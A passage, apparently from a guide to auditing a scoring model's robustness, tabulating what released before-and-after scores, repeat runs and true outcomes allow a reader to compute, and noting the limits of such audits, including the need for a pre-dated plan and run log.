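|---|---|
| Linked scores before and after each perturbation | Flip rates for any τ, pass mark or cutoff; flips in each direction; the spread of the shifts; bootstrap intervals |
| Scores from a repeat run without changes | Flips that occur without any perturbation |
| True outcomes | Accuracy, and robust error under the perturbations tested |
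| Access to the model and the original inputs | Results for new sizes and kinds of perturbation |

These calculations cover only the cases that the auditor perturbed. If the auditor reran only the 100 applications within 0.05 of the cutoff, a reader can't calculate the flip rate for a band of 0.10 from the file. A reader can estimate the rate for 3% errors by interpolating between the results for 2% and 4%, but this assumes that the shifts grow steadily. The released scores contain no information about digit swaps or errors in employment history.

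A reader also can't tell from the scores whether the auditor tried other perturbations and left them out. To check, the reader needs a plan dated before the first run and a log of every run.
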